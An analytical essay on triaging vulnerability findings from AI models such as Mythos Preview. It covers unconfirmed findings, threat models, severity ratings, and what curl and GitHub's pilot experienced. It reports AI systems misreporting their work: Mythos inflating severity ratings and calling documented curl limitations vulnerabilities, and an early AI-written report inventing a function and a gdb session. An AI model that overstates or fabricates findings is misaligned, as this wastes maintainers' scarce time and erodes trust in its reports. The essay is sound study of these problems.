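A newer case is harder to explain by a missing extension. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed so heavily that some have written papers on how to do it. FFmpeg's decoder numbers the slices in each frame and records in a table which slice each part of the picture belongs to, using 65,535 to mean "no slice". Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, but in a frame with 65,536 slices, a real slice gets the number 65,535. The decoder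 then treats a nonexistent part of the picture as real and writes outside its buffer.

Fuzzers had presumably run that comparison an enormous number of times, but nothing steered them toward inputs with so many slices, since the last slice executes the same code as the first. Someone reading the code can see that the table and the counter have different limits and ask what happens when the counter reaches the table's limit. The flaw is real but modest, because an attacker can write only a few bytes and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit.

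Both agents also ran the code, so neither case shows that reading code is better than running it. In each, reading suggested a test that fuzzing had not tried. Both accounts come from companies describing their own models, and they do not show how many flaws fuzzers find that models miss. The kernel study gives a more neutral sign that the two approaches find different flaws. Only 3 of its 100 flaws were among those that Syzbot, a service that continuously fuzzes the kernel, can discover.

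### How far a failed check should lower the odds

A reviewer can estimate how many real flaws remain among the unconfirmed findings. Let π be the share of all findings that are real, and let *r* and *f* again be the shares of real and false findings that the check confirms. Then the share of unconfirmed findings that are real is

π(1 − *r*) / [π(1 − *r*) + (1 − π)(1 − *f*)].

We can apply the hypothetical check from earlier, which confirms 75% of real flaws and 2% of false ones, to two lists of 100 findings. In one list 50 of the findings are real, and in the other 14 are.

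| | 50 of 100 findings real | 14 of 100 findings real |
|---|---|---|
| Real, confirmed | 37.5 | 10.5 |
| False, confirmed | 1 | 1.7 |
| Real, unconfirmed | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| False, unconfirmed | 49 | 84.3 |
| Share of unconfirmed findings that are real | 20% | 4% |
| Unconfirmed findings to read per real flaw | 5 | 25 |

Discarding the unconfirmed findings loses a quarter of the real flaws in either list. In the noisy list, a team would miss 3 or 4 flaws and avoid reading 88 findings. In the good list, it would miss 12 or 13 flaws and avoid reading about 62. Tencent's staff needed up to 20 minutes per warning. At 20 minutes per finding, recovering one real flaw would take about 8 hours in the noisy list and 1.6 hours in the good one. A team that has improved its model or its filters therefore has more reason to keep its unconfirmed findings than before.

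The 4% is close to the share of real flaws that experts found among the rejected findings from audited projects in the smart-contract study. That low share still came to roughly 100 flaws.

How much a failed check lowers the chance that a finding is real also depends on the type of flaw, because the failure multiplies the odds by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*). Suppose again that half the findings are real and that the check wrongly confirms 2% of the false ones, but with the recall from the kernel study. For out-of-bounds errors, where *r* was 87%, a failed run lowers the chance from 50% to about 12%. For race conditions, where *r* was 29%, it lowers the chance only to about 42%. If a check never confirms a certain type of flaw, as with the 12 database injections, its failure doesn't change the chance. These recall figures are probably too high for new findings, since the kernel agent started from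 the repair, so a failed run should be somewhat weaker evidence against a new finding.

### Drop, label or send to a person

Published systems treat unconfirmed findings in different ways, and the strictest approach is to drop them. *Ulysses* (2026), which describes a system for web software, argues that findings from language models need an executable proof before anyone sorts and prioritises them, so in practice a finding without one would not reach a reviewer.

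This makes sense when nearly all reports are false. Ding and colleagues report that by mid-2025 only about 5% of submissions to curl's reward program were valid, and that Stenberg ended the program in January 2026. If 5% of reports are real, a reviewer using the hypothetical check would have to read about 75 unconfirmed reports to find one real flaw that the check missed.

If a team drops the flaws it cannot reproduce, race conditions, logic errors and flaws behind a login will disappear from its list more often than memory errors do. A team that later uses the list to decide where its software is weak would see many memory errors and few races, partly because of how it tested.

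Labeling keeps the finding and records that it is unresolved. When a run is not feasible, the system in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* lists the conditions it could not settle and words its conclusion cautiously. Pourleyli and colleagues and Korda and Evron likewise do not count an unconfirmed finding as false. A label is most useful if it gives the reason, such as "needs a second user account" rather than just "unconfirmed", so that a reviewer knows what to do next. Somebody still has to act on the labels, though, and a long list of unresolved findings that nobody reads has the same effect as dropping them.

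A person can supply what an automatic test lacked, such as the right environment. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes a system that scans MCP servers, programs that give language models access to outside tools. The model proposes a test and its expected effect. An analyst then rebuilds the server's environment from its documentation, runs the test in a virtual machine and counts the finding as confirmed only if that effect occurs. A finding can therefore remain unconfirmed even after a manual test.

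Human review is slow and expensive, so most teams can review only some findings. Carlini and colleagues send their most severe findings to professional reviewers before telling the maintainers. Partly because this takes so long, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found by April 2026. The findings awaiting review already came with a proof of concept, and unconfirmed ones would take longer to check. Reviewers' time is probably best spent on unconfirmed findings that would be severe if real and are of a type the automatic test usually misses.

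## Deciding whether a reproduced bug is a security flaw

If a test triggers the claimed behaviour and the controls rule out a misleading test, the reviewer knows that the bug exists. To call it a vulnerability, the reviewer also has to know whether an attacker can supply the input, whether the behaviour crosses a boundary that the project promises to keep, and how much harm it could do. The answers depend on the threat model, which states who the attacker is and what access they start with. The reviewer cannot get a threat model from running the program.

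### The same crash under different threat models

A hypothetical program crashes whenever it reads a settings file with an overlong line. A tester can reproduce the crash whether or not it is a security flaw.

| Who can write the settings file | What the crash gives that person | Reasonable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user who runs the program | Nothing, since the user can stop the program anyway | A bug |
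| An administrator of the server | Nothing, for the same reason | A bug |
| Any customer of a hosting service that reads all its customers' files in one process | The power to cut off every other customer | A vulnerability |

Running the program can partly settle whether a bug is a security flaw. If a tester uploads the file that triggers the bug from an ordinary customer's account and the service stops for everybody, there is little doubt that it is one. But the tester first has to know that some people run the program as a service that accepts customers' files, and the developers may answer that they never meant it for that use.

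It can also be difficult to tell a vulnerability from intended behaviour. Peter Stöckli, a security researcher at GitHub, gives the example of a library function that executes commands in an interview for *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026). Executing commands may be the function's purpose. It is a vulnerability only if it is an unintended side effect, and attackers can exploit it only if untrusted data can reach it. GitHub's agents therefore begin an audit by listing a project's components, its entry points and the actions its users can take, and by recording what most of them are for. Microsoft's vulnerability-finding system, codenamed MDASH, also maps the exposed parts of a program and drafts threat models before it scans (*Defense at AI speed*, Microsoft, 2026).

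A model can infer the wrong purpose, so it helps if the project documents its limits. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* includes examples of problems the project does not consider vulnerabilities. Such a list only helps if reporters apply it, and the Mythos report on curl presented three documented shortcomings as vulnerabilities.

Rating severity involves the same questions in finer detail. Many reviewers use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns answers about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10 and a label of low, medium, high or critical. Some of its questions concern the harm, such as whether an attacker can read or change data. Others concern whether the attacker can act over a network, what privileges they need beforehand, and whether a victim has to do something. Reviewers cannot answer these questions about the attacker from a sanitizer report.

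Similar errors can therefore end up at opposite ends of the severity scale. Among the published flaws that its models found, Anthropic lists a buffer overflow in OpenSC as low and one in the telephone server Asterisk as critical. In both, overlong text runs past the end of a fixed-size buffer. The ratings probably differ mostly because the text comes from a profile, a kind of settings file, in OpenSC and from a telephone network message in Asterisk.

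### How Mythos's severity ratings held up

Anthropic's disclosure programme for open-source software provides a large set of data on how often reviewers agree with a model's severity ratings. Over several months, Anthropic had Mythos Preview scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and rate the severity of each candidate flaw it found. One of six outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, then tried to reproduce the issue, decided whether it was real and rated its severity again. For confirmed flaws, Anthropic checked whether a fix already existed and sent the maintainers a detailed report.

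Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results as of 22 May for 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. The lower two rows are calculated from the published counts.

| Result of the review | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, and still high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Valid, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not valid | 165 | 9.4% |

The first two rows together make up the 90.6% that Anthropic calls valid, which is a very good result for a model searching unfamiliar code. But a security team that planned its work by the model's ratings would have found that more than a third of its urgent items were not urgent. The 62.4% figure is also lenient, because it counts a finding that the model rated critical and the firm rated high as having kept its severity.

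"Valid" here means that the bug is real. Anthropic explains that the term includes bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix because the bugs fall outside the project's threat model or sit in code that the program rarely runs. The term includes them because the firms can confirm a bug, but Anthropic learns what the maintainers think only after they receive the report. The figure therefore uses roughly the most forgiving of the three senses of "false positive".

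### What nobody has reviewed

The 1,752 findings were a small and unusual part of the total. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) reports that the model had produced 23,019 candidates by 22 May and that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them. The figures were compiled by Echo, a company that sells software supply-chain security. Echo cautions that the firms probably did not review a random selection, so the share they found valid may only describe the best candidates.

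Anthropic's counts support this. Mythos rated 6,202 of its candidates (27%) high or critical, but candidates with those ratings made up about 90% of those reviewed. The firms had reviewed only about 150 of the roughly 16,800 candidates rated medium or low, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of the rest are real.

Even among the 6,202 findings rated high or critical, about 4,450 were waiting for review. Anthropic projects that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 will turn out to be high or critical, assuming that the unreviewed findings keep their rating as often as the reviewed ones did. If they kept it only half as often, the total would be about 2,500.

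The number of unreviewed candidates grew from about 21,000 in May to about 31,600 by 2 November. Over that period the models added about 15,000 candidates, while the firms reviewed about 4,500 and found about 96% of them valid. On 2 November, Anthropic counted 37,966 candidates from all its models, of which the firms had reviewed 6,376 and found 6,009 valid, or 94.2%. These counts cover all severities and do not update the 62.4% figure.

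Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports (63%) to maintainers without this review, often because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and it warns that these reports may contain false positives. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports and patched 629 flaws. Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure of impact than the firms' verdicts, but a slow one. A low patch count does not show that the reports were wrong, since several maintainers have told the company that they are short of time, and some have asked it to send reports more slowly.

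### An independent check of 27 ratings

By May, 88 of the findings had become published advisories, and 27 of those had CVE numbers. For these 27, Echo also compared Mythos's rating with the one that came from independent CVSS scoring and the affected maintainers.

| Severity | Mythos's rating | Rating after review |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

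The ratings disagreed in 14 cases, and in 13 of them Mythos rated the flaw too high. The exception was a flaw in jq, a tool for processing data files. Seven of the eight critical ratings were not upheld.

In two of the downgrades, the model missed limits on who could carry out the attack and what it would achieve. Temporal Server runs multi-step jobs and separates its users' jobs into namespaces. Mythos rated a flaw there critical because an attacker could control jobs in other namespaces. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would already need a namespace holding a privileged internal credential and could affect only jobs they knew about. In the storage system MinIO, Mythos rated a flaw critical, an outside firm rated it high and the maintainers settled on medium. The attack required a token that already gave top-level access to the cluster, and it only allowed reading.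 A test could have confirmed both flaws without showing how rarely an attacker would hold such credentials.

Echo's sample is small and the company has a commercial interest in such findings, but its results agree with those from Anthropic's larger sample. The published counts imply that 16 of the 23 flaws Mythos rated high or critical (70%) stayed in that range, compared with 69% of the valid findings in Anthropic's review. Echo's sample contains only flaws that ended in a published advisory, so it leaves out bugs that maintainers judged not to be vulnerabilities.

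XBOW reached a similar conclusion from separate tests. According to SecurityWeek's *Mythos Proves Potent in Vulnerability Discovery, Less Convincing Elsewhere*, the model tended to overstate the practical relevance of its findings. It could also be too literal, and sometimes rejected real flaws because the evidence did not formally meet its criteria.

### What curl's maintainers receive

*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides from 6 October, analyses an early report to curl of the kind maintainers call "AI slop". The function named as the cause did not exist, and the crash did not happen. The report included a made-up session in the gdb debugger that showed the contents of the processor's registers.

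Later reports were detailed, professional and, in Stenberg's words, "technically correct", but often wrong about security. He says AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding their security context, and his figures for curl support this.

In the spring of 2025, Stenberg's *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in*, posted under his online name bagder, counted 520 reports since curl had begun paying rewards for them. By April 2026, the rate of confirmed vulnerabilities was back at 15% to 16%, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), daily.dev's summary of one of his posts. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that curl received 45 claimed flaws in November 2026 from a service through which Anthropic scans open-source projects that sign up. The table combines these counts, and its middle row joins two estimates that may cover slightly different months.

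| Reports to curl | Vulnerabilities | Bugs, but not vulnerabilities | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six years of rewards (520 reports) | 15% | 20% | 65% |
| 2026, before the scanner | 15% to 16% | about 43% | about 41% |
| Anthropic's scanner (45 claims) | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The share of reports that described a vulnerability was about the same in 2026 as in the years when people wrote nearly all of them. The share that described a real defect of any kind rose from 35% to nearly 60%. In the scanner's batch it was 91% (41 of 45), close to the 94% that outside firms find valid in Anthropic's programme. But by curl's definition, 11% of those 45 claims were vulnerabilities.

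curl is an unusual project, and the 11% would probably be higher elsewhere. Mythos's own report on the code, quoted in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, calls it one of the most fuzzed and audited C codebases in existence, so its remaining flaws are likely to be minor. Stenberg also writes that the project has raised its bar for the lowest severity, and he mentions findings that depend on unrealistic combinations of options. A stricter bar lowers the confirmed rate even if the reports stay equally good.

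Skilled people working with models get similar results. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code in a collaboration with OpenAI and listed 22 issues. A week later, the curl project was treating one of them as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, a post to curl's mailing list.

Even maintainers can find it hard to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, describes confirming a vulnerability and then deciding that it was "just a bug". A week earlier, some reports had stemmed from unclear documentation, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. Maintainers also set different thresholds. Neil (2026) writes that his project has become far more selective about the severity of AI-generated reports and sometimes declines to issue a CVE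 for a minor flaw.

Accurate reports also take longer to handle than invented ones, according to Stenberg. He estimates hours to days per report, because somebody has to understand the problem before deciding whether it is a vulnerability. If each of the scanner's 45 claims took only two hours, the team would spend 18 hours per confirmed vulnerability, though it would also learn of 36 bugs worth fixing. By May 2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, as quoted by Willison (2026) in *26th May 2026*. The team refused all vulnerability reports in July so that it could rest, and since 26 October it has handled minor flaws in public.

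The curl team can't stop reading reports, because some of them matter. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, announced that the October release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, including one of high severity, only the third with that rating since 2021. The project chose that rating from four levels by its own judgement because it does not trust CVSS scores.

### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

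GitHub and its parent company Microsoft have tried sorting findings before maintainers see them. GitHub's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) describes a pilot that reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked private reports for six open-source projects. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes the pilot's stages.

| Stage | Who did it | Effect on the findings |
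|---|---|---|
| Scan | Microsoft's MAI Cyber model | Produced the raw findings |
| Merging | GitHub Security Lab | Removed duplicates |
| Manual check | Seven researchers from Microsoft's FORGE Lab | Removed findings they could not confirm and worked out a fix for the others |

The manual check took about two days for each of the six projects, which included the image tool ImageMagick and the networking library Netty. By 15 November the projects' maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws and released 14 of the fixes.

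If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one finding in twenty reached a maintainer. That fraction is not the precision, because some of the removed findings were duplicates of real flaws. 商傳媒 gives no counts for the individual stages, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from merging duplicates rather than from the researchers' judgement. There is also no published review of the rejected findings, as with most of the automated funnels.

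The pilot's fix rate of 56% is far above the 12% of Anthropic's reports that maintainers had patched by early November. But the pilot had advantages, since it covered only six projects, all already funded by a GitHub programme, and each report came with a proposed fix. The proposed fixes may matter a lot. One Netty maintainer said that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depends on maintainers' limited time. An ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding a report had usually taken 30 minutes to an hour.

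Microsoft's researchers have also used MDASH on the Linux kernel. Zhang (2026), in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, counts 33 CVE numbers and 38 merged fixes from 59 reports. For eight flaws, the researchers demonstrated that a local user could take full control of the machine. Such a demonstration largely settles whether a flaw is severe, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that a flaw is minor, because building one takes considerable skill and time.

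### Requiring a proof of concept with every report

Projects could also shift this work to reporters by accepting only reports with a proof of concept. Some organizations already have less strict rules. Socket's *OSS maintainers demand ability to block Copilot generated issues and PRs* reports that curl began requiring reporters to disclose any use of AI after receiving an invented report, and that the telecoms company Swisscom followed and also asked reporters to validate their claims first. According to Stöckli, GitHub Security Lab has a person check every report and includes a proof of concept in each one. Stöckli says these practices, along with a named contact who helps with the fix, contribute to a 95% fix rate.

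Requiring a working test works well against invented bugs, because nobody can write one for a function that does not exist. But the maintainers, or a machine they trust, have to run the test, because a made-up debugger session can look like real evidence. A working test also helps when reporters do not understand what they have sent. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that many of them cannot answer follow-up questions (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). He estimated that popular projects once received two or three bug reports a week and that some now receive hundreds at a time.

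How much a project would gain from requiring a working test depends on what kind of false report it receives. If the requirement had removed all the reports to curl that described no real defect, and no others, the share of vulnerabilities in the first six years would have risen from 15% to 43%. In the batch from Anthropic's scanner, it would have removed 4 of 45 claims and raised the share from 11% to 12%. The other 36 unsuccessful claims described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities, so requiring a test would not have removed them. Stenberg writes that slop has practically disappeared since the spring and that proofs of concept are now easy to produce, so the requirement now helps much less than it would have in 2025.

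The rule mainly disadvantages people who report flaws that are hard to trigger. If reporters could do no better than the agent in the kernel study, it would turn away 13% of genuine out-of-bounds errors and 71% of genuine race conditions. It would also turn away someone who noticed a missing permission check by reading the code but has no second account to test it with, or could test it only on somebody else's live service. Producing a proof by hand takes more effort than producing one with an AI agent, so the rule may discourage careful readers more than it discourages mass submissions.

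A project could instead require proof that an attacker gains something, which would filter out the "just a bug" reports. That proof is much harder to get. Shakevsky and colleagues' system produced fewer than half as many end-to-end proofs as isolated ones, and nobody knows how many of the remaining flaws attackers could exploit with more effort.

When a flaw is hard to test, a report can still identify the code path, the access an attacker must already have and what the attacker would gain. Maintainers can often check these faster than they can rebuild a test environment. The Temporal flaw was downgraded from critical to low because of the access an attacker needs.
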